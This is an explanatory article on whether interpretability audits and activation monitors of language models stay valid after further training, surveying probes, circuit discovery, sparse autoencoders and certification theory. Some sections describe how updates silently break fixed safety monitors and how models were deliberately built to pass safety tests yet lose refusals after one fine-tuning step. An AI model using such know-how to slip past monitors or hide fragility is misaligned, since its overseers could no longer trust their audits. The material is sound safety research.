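# Whether interpretability audits stay valid after further training or fine-tuning

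## What an interpretability audit claims, and what further training can do to it

An interpretability audit supports a stated claim about an AI model by examining the model's internals. A behavioural test feeds a model inputs and scores its outputs, while an interpretability audit looks at what the network computes in between, to find out what the model represents, how it arrives at an answer, or whether it contains a mechanism its developers would not want. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this field as the attempt to understand a network's decision-making well enough to predict its behaviour or put the knowledge to other practical use. Auditors work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training, and training usually continues afterwards.

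Suppose a developer is preparing a chat assistant for release. At one checkpoint, auditors train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to flag harmful requests. They set its threshold so that it catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a test set and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. They also trace the model's refusals to a few components in its middle layers, and search for a mechanism for deceiving users but find none. The developer cites these results in the safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Two weeks later, the developer trains the model further to improve its coding. The developer keeps running the same classifier and keeps the audit findings on file, but nobody has examined the new weights.

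Monitors of this kind are "often trained once and then kept fixed" while the model changes, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls the assumption that whatever the monitor reads inside the model will stay where it was an "implicit contract". Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, writes about behavioural fairness audits of rented models, but the paper's term temporal validity is useful here too. It means the period during which an audit result still accurately describes whatever model is offered under the audited name. Facchini also distinguishes the property from the evidence for it. The updated assistant may well refuse through exactly the components that the auditors found, but the old audit does not establish that it does, and nothing in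 the old report shows when it stops being true.

### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. Activations change with the input, but the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until someone trains the model again.

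Each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting what earlier layers wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a sum, which in simplified form is h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ). Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds by moving information between token positions, and m(ℓ) is what a block called the MLP adds by transforming information at a single position. This matters for audits because a component in layer 30 takes its input from everything the lower layers have written, so changing the weights of layer 5 can alter what layer 30 does even if layer 30's own weights stay the same.

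A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as harmfulness. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier for a property chosen in advance. To find a direction for harmfulness, for example, researchers collect activation vectors h for labelled requests and fit a vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the dictionary, z contains the weight on each entry, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the use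 of many entries. People or other models then label each entry by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Probes and dictionaries describe what the activations contain. A circuit claim is a hypothesis about computation, namely that a particular subset of components and connections carries out a task. Researchers test it by activation patching. To test a proposed refusal circuit, for example, they save the activations of its components while the model processes a harmful request, insert them while it processes a harmless one, and measure how far the output moves towards refusal. Steering is a simpler method in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations, h + αv, and check whether the behaviour changes.

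### Four claims and their demands

The findings in the example contain four different claims, because the classifier alone supports two of them. The claims differ considerably in what must be true of the new weights for them to still hold.

A *representation claim* is that activations at a certain layer carry a certain property. The evidence is a probe that does well on examples it was not fitted to. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the evidence they require, and they class this evidence as an association. Using refusal as an example, they hold that a good probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. For a representation claim to hold after an update, an equally simple probe, trained afresh on the new activations, has to separate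 the classes at that layer. The probe's direction can change, because the claim is not about a particular direction. A flexible classifier can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend fitting a control probe to randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better the real probe does.

A *monitoring claim* is that this particular probe, at this threshold, detects the property at this error rate. Here w, b and the threshold are all fixed, so the new activations have to fall on the same sides of the same boundary, which is a much stricter requirement. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) distinguishes keeping most of a representation from keeping it closely enough for a fixed linear classifier. If every score rises by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones just as well, but it raises more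 false alarms. A monitor's AUROC, which measures ranking, can therefore hold steady while its operating point, the pair of error rates at the deployed threshold, changes. A further problem for monitors that read the model's own replies is that the updated model writes different ones.

A *causal claim* is that a mechanism (a circuit) produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues break it into parts that auditors can measure. Let M be a score for the behaviour, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests. The circuit is necessary to the degree that M falls when researchers overwrite its activations with neutral values, measured as 1 − M(circuit removed)/M(full model). It is sufficient to the degree that M is preserved when they overwrite everything else, measured as M(circuit alone)/M(full model). It is specific if the same interventions leave other behaviours mostly unchanged.

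Auditors often have weaker evidence than this. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch identifies components that can shift the behaviour, but doesn't show whether other components could do so equally well. An auditor who calls the patched components "the refusal mechanism" on that evidence has already claimed too much, and if the claim fails at a later checkpoint, training may not be the cause.

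After an update, a causal claim still holds only if the same interventions have about the same effects in the new weights, on the same prompts and by the same metric. Keeping the method the same matters because the choice of contrasting prompt can by itself change the outcome of a patching experiment, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. The claim can also fail when the circuit has not changed. If training builds a second route to refusal, the audited components still work as before but are no longer necessary for refusal.

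An *absence claim* is that the auditors found no dangerous mechanism of a given type. This remains true after further training because it describes a past search, but readers want to infer that the model now in use has no such mechanism, which requires a search of the new weights. For the other three claims, re-auditors can return to a known layer, probe or set of components, but for an absence claim they have no such starting point, and a new mechanism could be anywhere in the network.

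Even before further training, the strength of the claim depends on how the auditors searched. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish looking for components that match a proposed concept from taking the network apart and working out what the parts do. A search that starts from concepts covers only those on the auditors' list. A search through an SAE covers only what its dictionary captures, and Lan and colleagues note that a feature may fail to fire on some cases of the concept it supposedly represents. Auditors can estimate how much a search misses by planting a known mechanism in a copy of the model and checking whether the search finds it, but that estimate also applies only to the checkpoint tested. After further training, a dictionary learned from the old activations may fit the new ones badly, and finding nothing would then be weak evidence that nothing is there.

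### How the weights change

Developers change models in several ways after an audit, often one after another. Continued pretraining resumes the original task of predicting the next token, usually on new text, and can adjust every weight. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training, another kind of post-training, uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

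Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a program instead of a human judge to score outputs, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing mathematical answers with an answer key. If the reward depends only on the result, training strengthens whatever internal mechanism produced a rewarded result, and the objective does not favour the mechanism that the auditors mapped.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view described in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it format and style. If that is right, an audit's claims about what a model represents should mostly hold after post-training. The hypothesis gives less support to causal claims, because a model can keep a representation intact and use it differently when it produces an answer.

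Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of this training with far fewer trainable parameters. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training 131,072 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. Freezing W is not enough to keep an audit of the original model valid, because the adapted model's activations are computed with W + BA, whether the developer keeps the adapter separate or merges it into the weights.

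Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits, commonly eight or four. The simplest form involves no training and rounds each number to a nearby value on a coarser grid. Developers also train adapters on top of quantized models, a method called QLoRA.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* defines distillation, for reasoning models, as fine-tuning a base model on reasoning traces written by a stronger one. If the auditors examined the base model, distillation is a heavy round of fine-tuning, and the old layers and directions at least have counterparts in the distilled model. If they examined the stronger model, their probes and circuits have no obvious place in the distilled model, which has its own weights and perhaps a different number of layers.

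### What can become of an audited mechanism

In the example, the developer now has a new checkpoint and a report on the old one. The auditors can apply the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe), train a new one on the new activations (a refitted probe), and repeat their interventions on the refusal components. The table lists what may have happened and the observations that would suggest each possibility.

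| Outcome | In the example | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism persists | The same components drive refusal, and the harmfulness direction has not moved | The frozen probe keeps its error rates, and removing the components costs as much refusal as before |
| It shifts its encoding | The layer still separates harmful from harmless requests, along another direction | The frozen probe gets worse and a refitted probe recovers the loss; steering works along the new direction better than along the old |
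| It acquires a new use | The direction still marks harmful requests, but later layers do something else with it | The frozen probe still works, while steering along the direction no longer changes refusal, or changes a different behaviour |
| Another mechanism replaces it | The model still refuses, through other components | The refusal rate holds, but the old components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it |
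| A new mechanism appears beside it | The old components work as before, and the model has gained another route to refusal or an unrelated new behaviour | The old components are still sufficient but less necessary; if the new behaviour is unrelated, only a fresh search shows it |

No single test separates all five. Duan compares frozen with refitted probes to tell a signal that has moved from one that training has erased. The comparison works for that purpose, but it cannot tell persistence from a new use, because the property is still readable along the old direction in both cases. Laubrock's distinction between what a model represents and how that representation is read out in its answer explains why. Probes measure the representation, and only an intervention shows what the rest of the network does with it. A refitted probe that performs poorly also doesn't prove that the property has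 gone, since the property may be present at another layer or in a form too complicated for a linear classifier.

Two further tests use both checkpoints together. In cross-model patching, which *Weight Patching* (2026) describes, researchers copy activations from one checkpoint into the other while both process the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs. If the new checkpoint behaves just as well with the old checkpoint's activations at the refusal components, its later layers can still use the old encoding. Laubrock also uses model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other to show at what depth a change took place.

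*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists ways patching can mislead: the inserted activations may be unlike anything the receiving network normally produces, the score may be a poor choice, or the intervention may activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use. A failed transplant between checkpoints therefore suggests that the mechanism has changed but doesn't prove it. Repeating the original necessity and sufficiency tests inside the new model gives better evidence.

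The last row of the table, an unrelated new mechanism, is the hardest to rule out because it can leave the results of the frozen probe, the refitted probe and every intervention on the refusal components unchanged. Auditors have to search for such a mechanism, but they can narrow the search by concentrating on what differs between the two checkpoints, for instance with a crosscoder (a sparse dictionary trained on both at once).

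## What theory says about certifying a model that will be changed

Developers could skip much of this re-examination if the old audit and some facts about the later training together guaranteed something about the new weights. Researchers have proved that no such guarantee exists for tests that use only a model's outputs. They have found guarantees for audits with access to the weights, but these work on small networks and become loose on large ones.

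### Why outputs cannot certify an updated model

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) studies black-box evaluation, which tests only a model's behaviour. It starts with a set O of forbidden input–output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with any answer that provides them. A model is O-aligned if it never produces a pair in O. Given a set V of training examples, a model is V-robust if it remains O-aligned after one gradient descent step of any size on V. Such a step changes the model's weights in a direction that lowers its error on those examples. V-robustness is a minimal requirement, because real fine-tuning takes many steps.

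They prove that an O-aligned model need not be V-robust, and that no black-box test can determine whether it is, even with unlimited queries. This holds for any non-empty O and V, including a V of harmless examples unrelated to O.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the last two layers of a network are linear, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, so that the output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, where x is the vector from the layers below. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W₂ with W₂R and W₁ with R⁻¹W₁ gives a network with the same output for every input, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. But the two networks respond differently to training, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix.

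Suppose two networks each have two layers, with a single weight in each layer. Network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and network B has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Both compute f(x) = x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Each is then trained for one step on the same example, x = 1 with target 1.1, using the loss ½(f(x) − y)² and a step size of 0.1. In A, both weights rise to 1.01 and the output at x = 1 becomes 1.02. In B, w₁ doubles to 0.2 because its gradient is proportional to w₂, while w₂ barely changes, and the output becomes 2.00.

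With two or more hidden units, R gives enough freedom to choose what the updated model will output for a particular input x₀. Write eᵢ for the model's error on training example xᵢ, and x̄ for the sum of all the eᵢxᵢ. After one step of size η, the output is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η[(x̄·x₀) W₂SW₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀] + c,

where S = RRᵀ and c does not depend on R. The current output f(x₀) does not depend on R either, so an adversary can choose R to make the updated output take any forbidden value, with no visible change beforehand. With h hidden units, a single update can trigger up to h − 1 forbidden pairs at once.

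The proof uses squared error and trains only the last two layers. The model must also make some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero. The formula requires that x̄ and x₀ are not orthogonal and that W₁x̄ and W₁x₀ do not lie along the same line. Bakman and colleagues regard these conditions as mild. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a fragile twin exists, and ordinary training might never produce one.

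To show that language models can be this fragile, they deliberately trained the weakness into some. Their modified Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. After one training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples, the figure was under 9 per cent, while the unmodified model stayed at 97 per cent. They leave open whether anything so extreme arises without an adversary.

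### Whether access to the weights helps

In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification requires examining the weights, the update rule or the behaviour of the updated model. An interpretability audit examines the model's internals, so the theorem does not rule it out. Anyone with the weights, the training data and the step size can compute the update and test the result.

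An audit that only reads the old checkpoint's activations gains much less. The twins in the proof have identical activations everywhere except between the last two layers, so probes and sparse autoencoders at any other layer would give the same results on both. Between those two layers, the activations differ by an invertible linear map, so a linear probe fitted there can separate the classes equally well in either twin. The weights do differ, and an auditor might notice that one layer of network B is a hundred times the size of the other, but would still have to work out what that means for a particular update.

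Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, found a similar problem in real models. They trained versions of three small open models that refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals but were much easier to push into compliance. A frozen probe from the original model had an AUROC of about 1.0 on both the original and altered versions, so its score did not reveal the difference. Trial fine-tuning on harmful data did reveal it, because the altered models reached high compliance within five steps and the originals needed 10 to 25.

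A trial update mainly gives information about similar updates. After one step on grade-school maths problems, the fragile Llama model still answered 92 per cent of the AdvBench requests safely. An auditor who had tried only maths data would have passed a model whose safety collapses after one step on general instructions.

Auditors can conclude more by making assumptions about the model's past or future. If they know how the developer trained it and that nobody had a reason to hide anything, they can treat a deliberately built twin as unlikely, although this doesn't certify anything. If the developer commits to using particular data or keeping the weights within certain limits, the auditors have fewer possible updates to consider.

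### When fine-tuning leaves features in place

The main theoretical reason to expect old findings to survive is that fine-tuning may change the weights very little. Let θ₀ be the audited weights and u the change that training makes to them. If u is small enough, the new output is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + u) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·u,

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses the term *lazy training* for the case in which the model behaves like this linear approximation. The sensitivities stay fixed, and training only decides how to combine them. In the idealised version of this picture the model's internal representation hardly moves, so probes and dictionaries fitted on the old checkpoint should still work.

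In lazy training, a similarity score called the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), determines how much training on one input changes the output on another. One step of gradient descent changes the output at x₀ by −η times the sum of K(x₀, xᵢ)eᵢ over the training examples. For the two-layer network above, this sum is the expression in square brackets, which contains R. Two models with the same outputs can therefore have different kernels, so black-box certification still fails even if we assume lazy training. But an auditor who has the weights can use the kernel at the old checkpoint to predict the effect of a proposed training set for as long as training stays lazy.

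Whether language models stay in this regime depends on the task and the settings. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) works out conditions under which fine-tuning can follow the kernel picture. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) says these conditions concern the prompts and the scale of training, and also reports a check of laziness on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. Developers can encourage laziness by penalising distance from the original weights, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Size alone doesn't guarantee that a network stays in the linear regime. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that even infinitely wide networks can leave it, and can perform better when they do.

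The alternative is the *rich* or feature-learning regime, in which training changes the features themselves. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds, in a simplified setting, that small learning rates keep a network close to its pretrained features, while large ones push it into the rich regime, where it forgets many pretrained features that the new task does not need. The chat assistant could lose its harmfulness feature during the coding update, because few coding tasks depend on that feature.

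The outcome can also depend on the model's weights before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse diagonal linear networks, two-layer networks in which each input has its own weights and does not mix with the others. Fine-tuning in these networks can be lazy or rich, and can build on pretraining or ignore it, which gives four regimes. Initial weights that are smaller in the first layer than in the second help a network both reuse and refine its features.

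That ratio affects how the learned function is spread across the two layers, and therefore what fine-tuning does later, but not which function pretraining finds. Two networks can therefore compute the same function after ordinary pretraining and then diverge during fine-tuning, much like networks A and B but without an adversary. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial settings also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

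### Why a small change in weights can change behaviour

Even if training leaves the features unchanged, a small change in the weights applied to them can reverse a decision. Consider a linear readout with 4,096 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and an activation vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. Suppose the products mostly cancel, leaving a score of 2, and the model refuses when the score is positive. Training then changes each weight by 0.001, or 1 per cent. If every change lowers the score, it falls by 4,096 × 0.001 ≈ 4.1 to −2.1, and the model stops refusing. If the changes have random signs, they typically move the score by only about 0.06.

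The weights have moved the same distance in both cases, so distance alone does not show whether the decision stays the same. Random signs are also a poor model of training, which adjusts all the weights towards a common objective. The same arithmetic applies to a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the activations drift by 1 per cent.

In the example, the score can change by at most the length of the weight change times the length of the activation vector (64). A score of 2 therefore stays positive if the weight change is shorter than 2/64 ≈ 0.031, about half of the example's 0.064. To use this limit, an auditor has to know how far the score was from zero and how large the activations are, as well as how far the weights moved.

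For a whole model, the auditor also has to know how strongly the layers amplify a change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) shows that the rate of unsafe responses changes by at most L‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the distance the weights have moved and L, a Lipschitz constant, is the most that the rate can change per unit of distance. A similar bound limits how far activations can shift along a refusal direction. The paper does not estimate L, which can be large, and the bound cannot be calculated without it. The bound also assumes smoothness, which breaks down if the model always picks its most probable token, because its output can then jump when two tokens swap rank.

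*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that an update was small, low-rank or sparse. A developer can give these proofs to outsiders without revealing the weights. They could help enforce a limit on updates, but such a proof "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves".

Developers often constrain the outputs instead, by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Latif and colleagues show that an average divergence of κ keeps the change in the unsafe rate within √(κ/2), so a κ of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. The result holds only for the kind of prompts on which κ has been bounded. In their experiment, the penalty applied to prompts with a safety instruction attached and gave no bound for the same requests without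 the instruction. A low divergence also does not show that the internals are unchanged, since networks A and B have identical outputs but different internals.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a bound a developer could use. Its method computes a region around the current weights where every point meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data with any algorithm, and move the weights back into the region if they leave it. In principle, the requirement could be a limit on a monitor's error rate.

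Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so they give each weight a permitted interval and compute bounds on the worst-case outputs layer by layer. These bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and in a deep network they may allow almost no change to the early layers, which is a serious obstacle for language models with dozens of layers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks reliable certificates that a model stays aligned after adapter merging, quantization, distillation or local fine-tuning.

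### Why claims of absence are the hardest to carry forward

When re-auditors check a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, they have no known component to re-examine, and the mechanism they are looking for may not have existed during the first audit.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can create a feature the original network lacked. They study a two-layer network that has already learned m of the m + 1 features a new task requires and has a spare hidden unit with tiny weights pointing in a random direction. The output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, and each hidden unit turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its initial length. A unit of length 0.01 turns on the order of 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1. In the limit, the spare unit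 turns to align with the missing feature while the other m stay still. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension, regardless of how many features the network already had.

An auditor who examined this network before fine-tuning would correctly report that the new feature was absent. Afterwards, the old features would all remain, so a re-audit limited to them would find nothing wrong. A better search of the old weights would not have helped, because the spare unit's direction was random and the new feature came from the new data. In the fragile Llama model, by contrast, the researchers had trained in the harmful responses before the update, so a thorough enough search might have found some trace of them. Because Boursier and Flammarion's proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features and a single new feature, it shows that fine-tuning can add a feature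 that a search of the old weights could not have found, but not how often this happens in language models.

Lazy training does not guarantee that a behaviour an audit found absent will stay absent either, because a model can acquire a new behaviour by using its existing features differently. A model may represent deception because its training text describes it, yet have no mechanism for deceiving users. Later training could connect that representation to the model's answers without creating any new feature. New behaviour can also go well beyond the training task, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to broad misbehaviour.

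The old search alone is therefore no evidence about the new weights. To conclude that the updated model is free of the mechanism, a developer also needs evidence that the training in between did not produce it. That evidence has to come from knowledge of the training data and rewards, or from a new search.

### What theory leaves to experiment

None of these results predicts the error rate of an old probe after two weeks of reinforcement learning. Researchers have to measure how far ordinary post-training moves the features of large models, which features it drops and how often new ones appear. Theory does suggest that old probes should stay accurate longer under low learning rates and penalties on distance from the original model, and that features the new task does not use should be at greater risk.

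Latif and colleagues proposed a test of this kind but did not run it. They would extract the refusal direction before and after safety training, with and without a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values, and compare how far the direction turns and how strongly harmful prompts still activate it. To interpret such a comparison, researchers also need to know how much the result varies when they repeat the measurement on unchanged weights. This is especially important for circuits, where several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

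## How much audit results vary when the model has not changed

Suppose the auditors trace the assistant's refusals to 25 connections between components before the coding update and 25 after it, with 18 in common. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets, which here is 18/32, or 0.56. If two audits of the old checkpoint also tend to overlap by about 0.56, the comparison gives no evidence that the update rewired any of the refusal circuit.

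In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched repeatedly for circuits in unchanged models, using a different sample of prompts each time. The average overlap between the results was 0.561.

### Repeating a circuit search on the same weights

Automated circuit discovery estimates the effect of patching each connection with the signal from a contrasting prompt. It averages this effect over a sample of prompts and keeps the connections that score highest. In GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Exact measurement is slow, so most tools approximate it with gradients. With one common approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The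 cut-off adds to the variation in results, because a connection just above it on one sample can fall just below it on the next.

To test how much finished circuits vary, researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the whole search on each. They used three models of up to about a billion parameters and three simple tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom threw the ball to" with "Anna". The circuits overlapped more, at about 0.8, when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones instead of bootstrapping. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the original's distinct prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The bootstrapped circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per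 cent of inputs on average, so some of the instability may come from circuits that were poor explanations to begin with.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. Seven versions of the method were run on the same data with an instruction-tuned Llama model. In a task about comparing years, one version's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit, although their error rates were almost the same. One of the two circuits had 10 connections and the other had 28, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

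### What auditors count and how they compare it

Overlap also depends on whether auditors count large or small parts of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models of two to four billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the parts of the model that ranked in the top tenth by score on at least half of 1,000 prompts. A circuit is *consistent* if it covers most of the parts that matter on any one prompt. It is *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The table gives results for two discovery methods, EAP-IG (a refinement of EAP) and RelP.

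| Measure | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's top-scoring parts that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost when researchers remove the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |
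| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

An auditor who compares attention heads and MLP blocks might find the refusal circuit intact after an update only because the method returns much the same blocks for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. An auditor who compares neurons might report a large change, although even two prompts at the same checkpoint rely on different neurons. Switching methods between audits would make the comparison even less reliable, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). Extracting a circuit for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, is a useful control. If the old refusal circuit overlaps with the new one no more than with the arithmetic circuit, the overlap is weak evidence that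 the refusal circuit survived the update.

The method used to compare two models can make their mechanisms look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. The ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped by 0.666, but many heads had tied scores. The software broke ties by listing heads in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same head numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

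The researchers also extracted circuits twice from the same checkpoint, and the top connection groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, however, random choices from the same candidates would have overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, because there were few candidates. A high overlap is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance. Overlap was 0.79 within a checkpoint and 0.16 between checkpoints, but this gap may not reflect only changes in the model, because the two experiments used different training seeds and extraction code.

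### Several circuits for one behaviour

More prompts and better estimates can reduce sampling noise, but they don't help if several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well, a problem known as *non-identifiability*. For example, the logical function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the outputs would be the same.

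Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. Larger networks had more explanations, while training on several functions at once reduced the number.

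Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, so it is not limited to toy networks. They searched for a subgraph that could perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, yet both chose the right name every time. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each subgraph therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, and an auditor who had found only one could easily have mistaken it for the only IOI circuit.

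Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits coexist in normal operation, rather than being backups that switch on after damage. This is harder to establish than the overlap figure, because a search that sets most of the network to zero may find circuits that work only under those conditions. Either way, if auditors search again after the coding update and find a different refusal circuit, it may have existed before the update.

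Auditors can avoid this variation by testing the old circuit in the new weights instead of searching again, but the scores they would use also have problems. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four discovery methods on ten small models with known circuits and on four tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had mapped in pretrained models. They ran each method 30 times per task and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the full model's answer on unseen prompts. On the models with known circuits, EAP-IG averaged over 99 per cent on every task, while EAP averaged 26 per cent on one task and 59 per cent on another. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a method found the known circuit, since another circuit might produce the same answers.

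Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits using *faithfulness*, a standard score for how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. On the pretrained models, the circuit that scored better reproduced the model's answers less well in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The shortfall was usually small, averaging one to two percentage points in those pairs. They attribute the errors partly to the test itself, which replaces the signals the circuit normally receives from the rest of the network. When they restored some of the original signals, they could reverse the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. An update that alters those surrounding signals could therefore change a circuit's score even if the circuit's own weights stay the same.

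### Dictionaries that differ between random seeds

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, because the random seed that sets their starting weights affects which features end up in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. With about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise.

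Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement on GPT-2, using 96 seeds and dictionaries of about 16,000 features. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none, and the stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

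Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well but have few closely matching features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to those of the large run, but only 2 per cent of the features met a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

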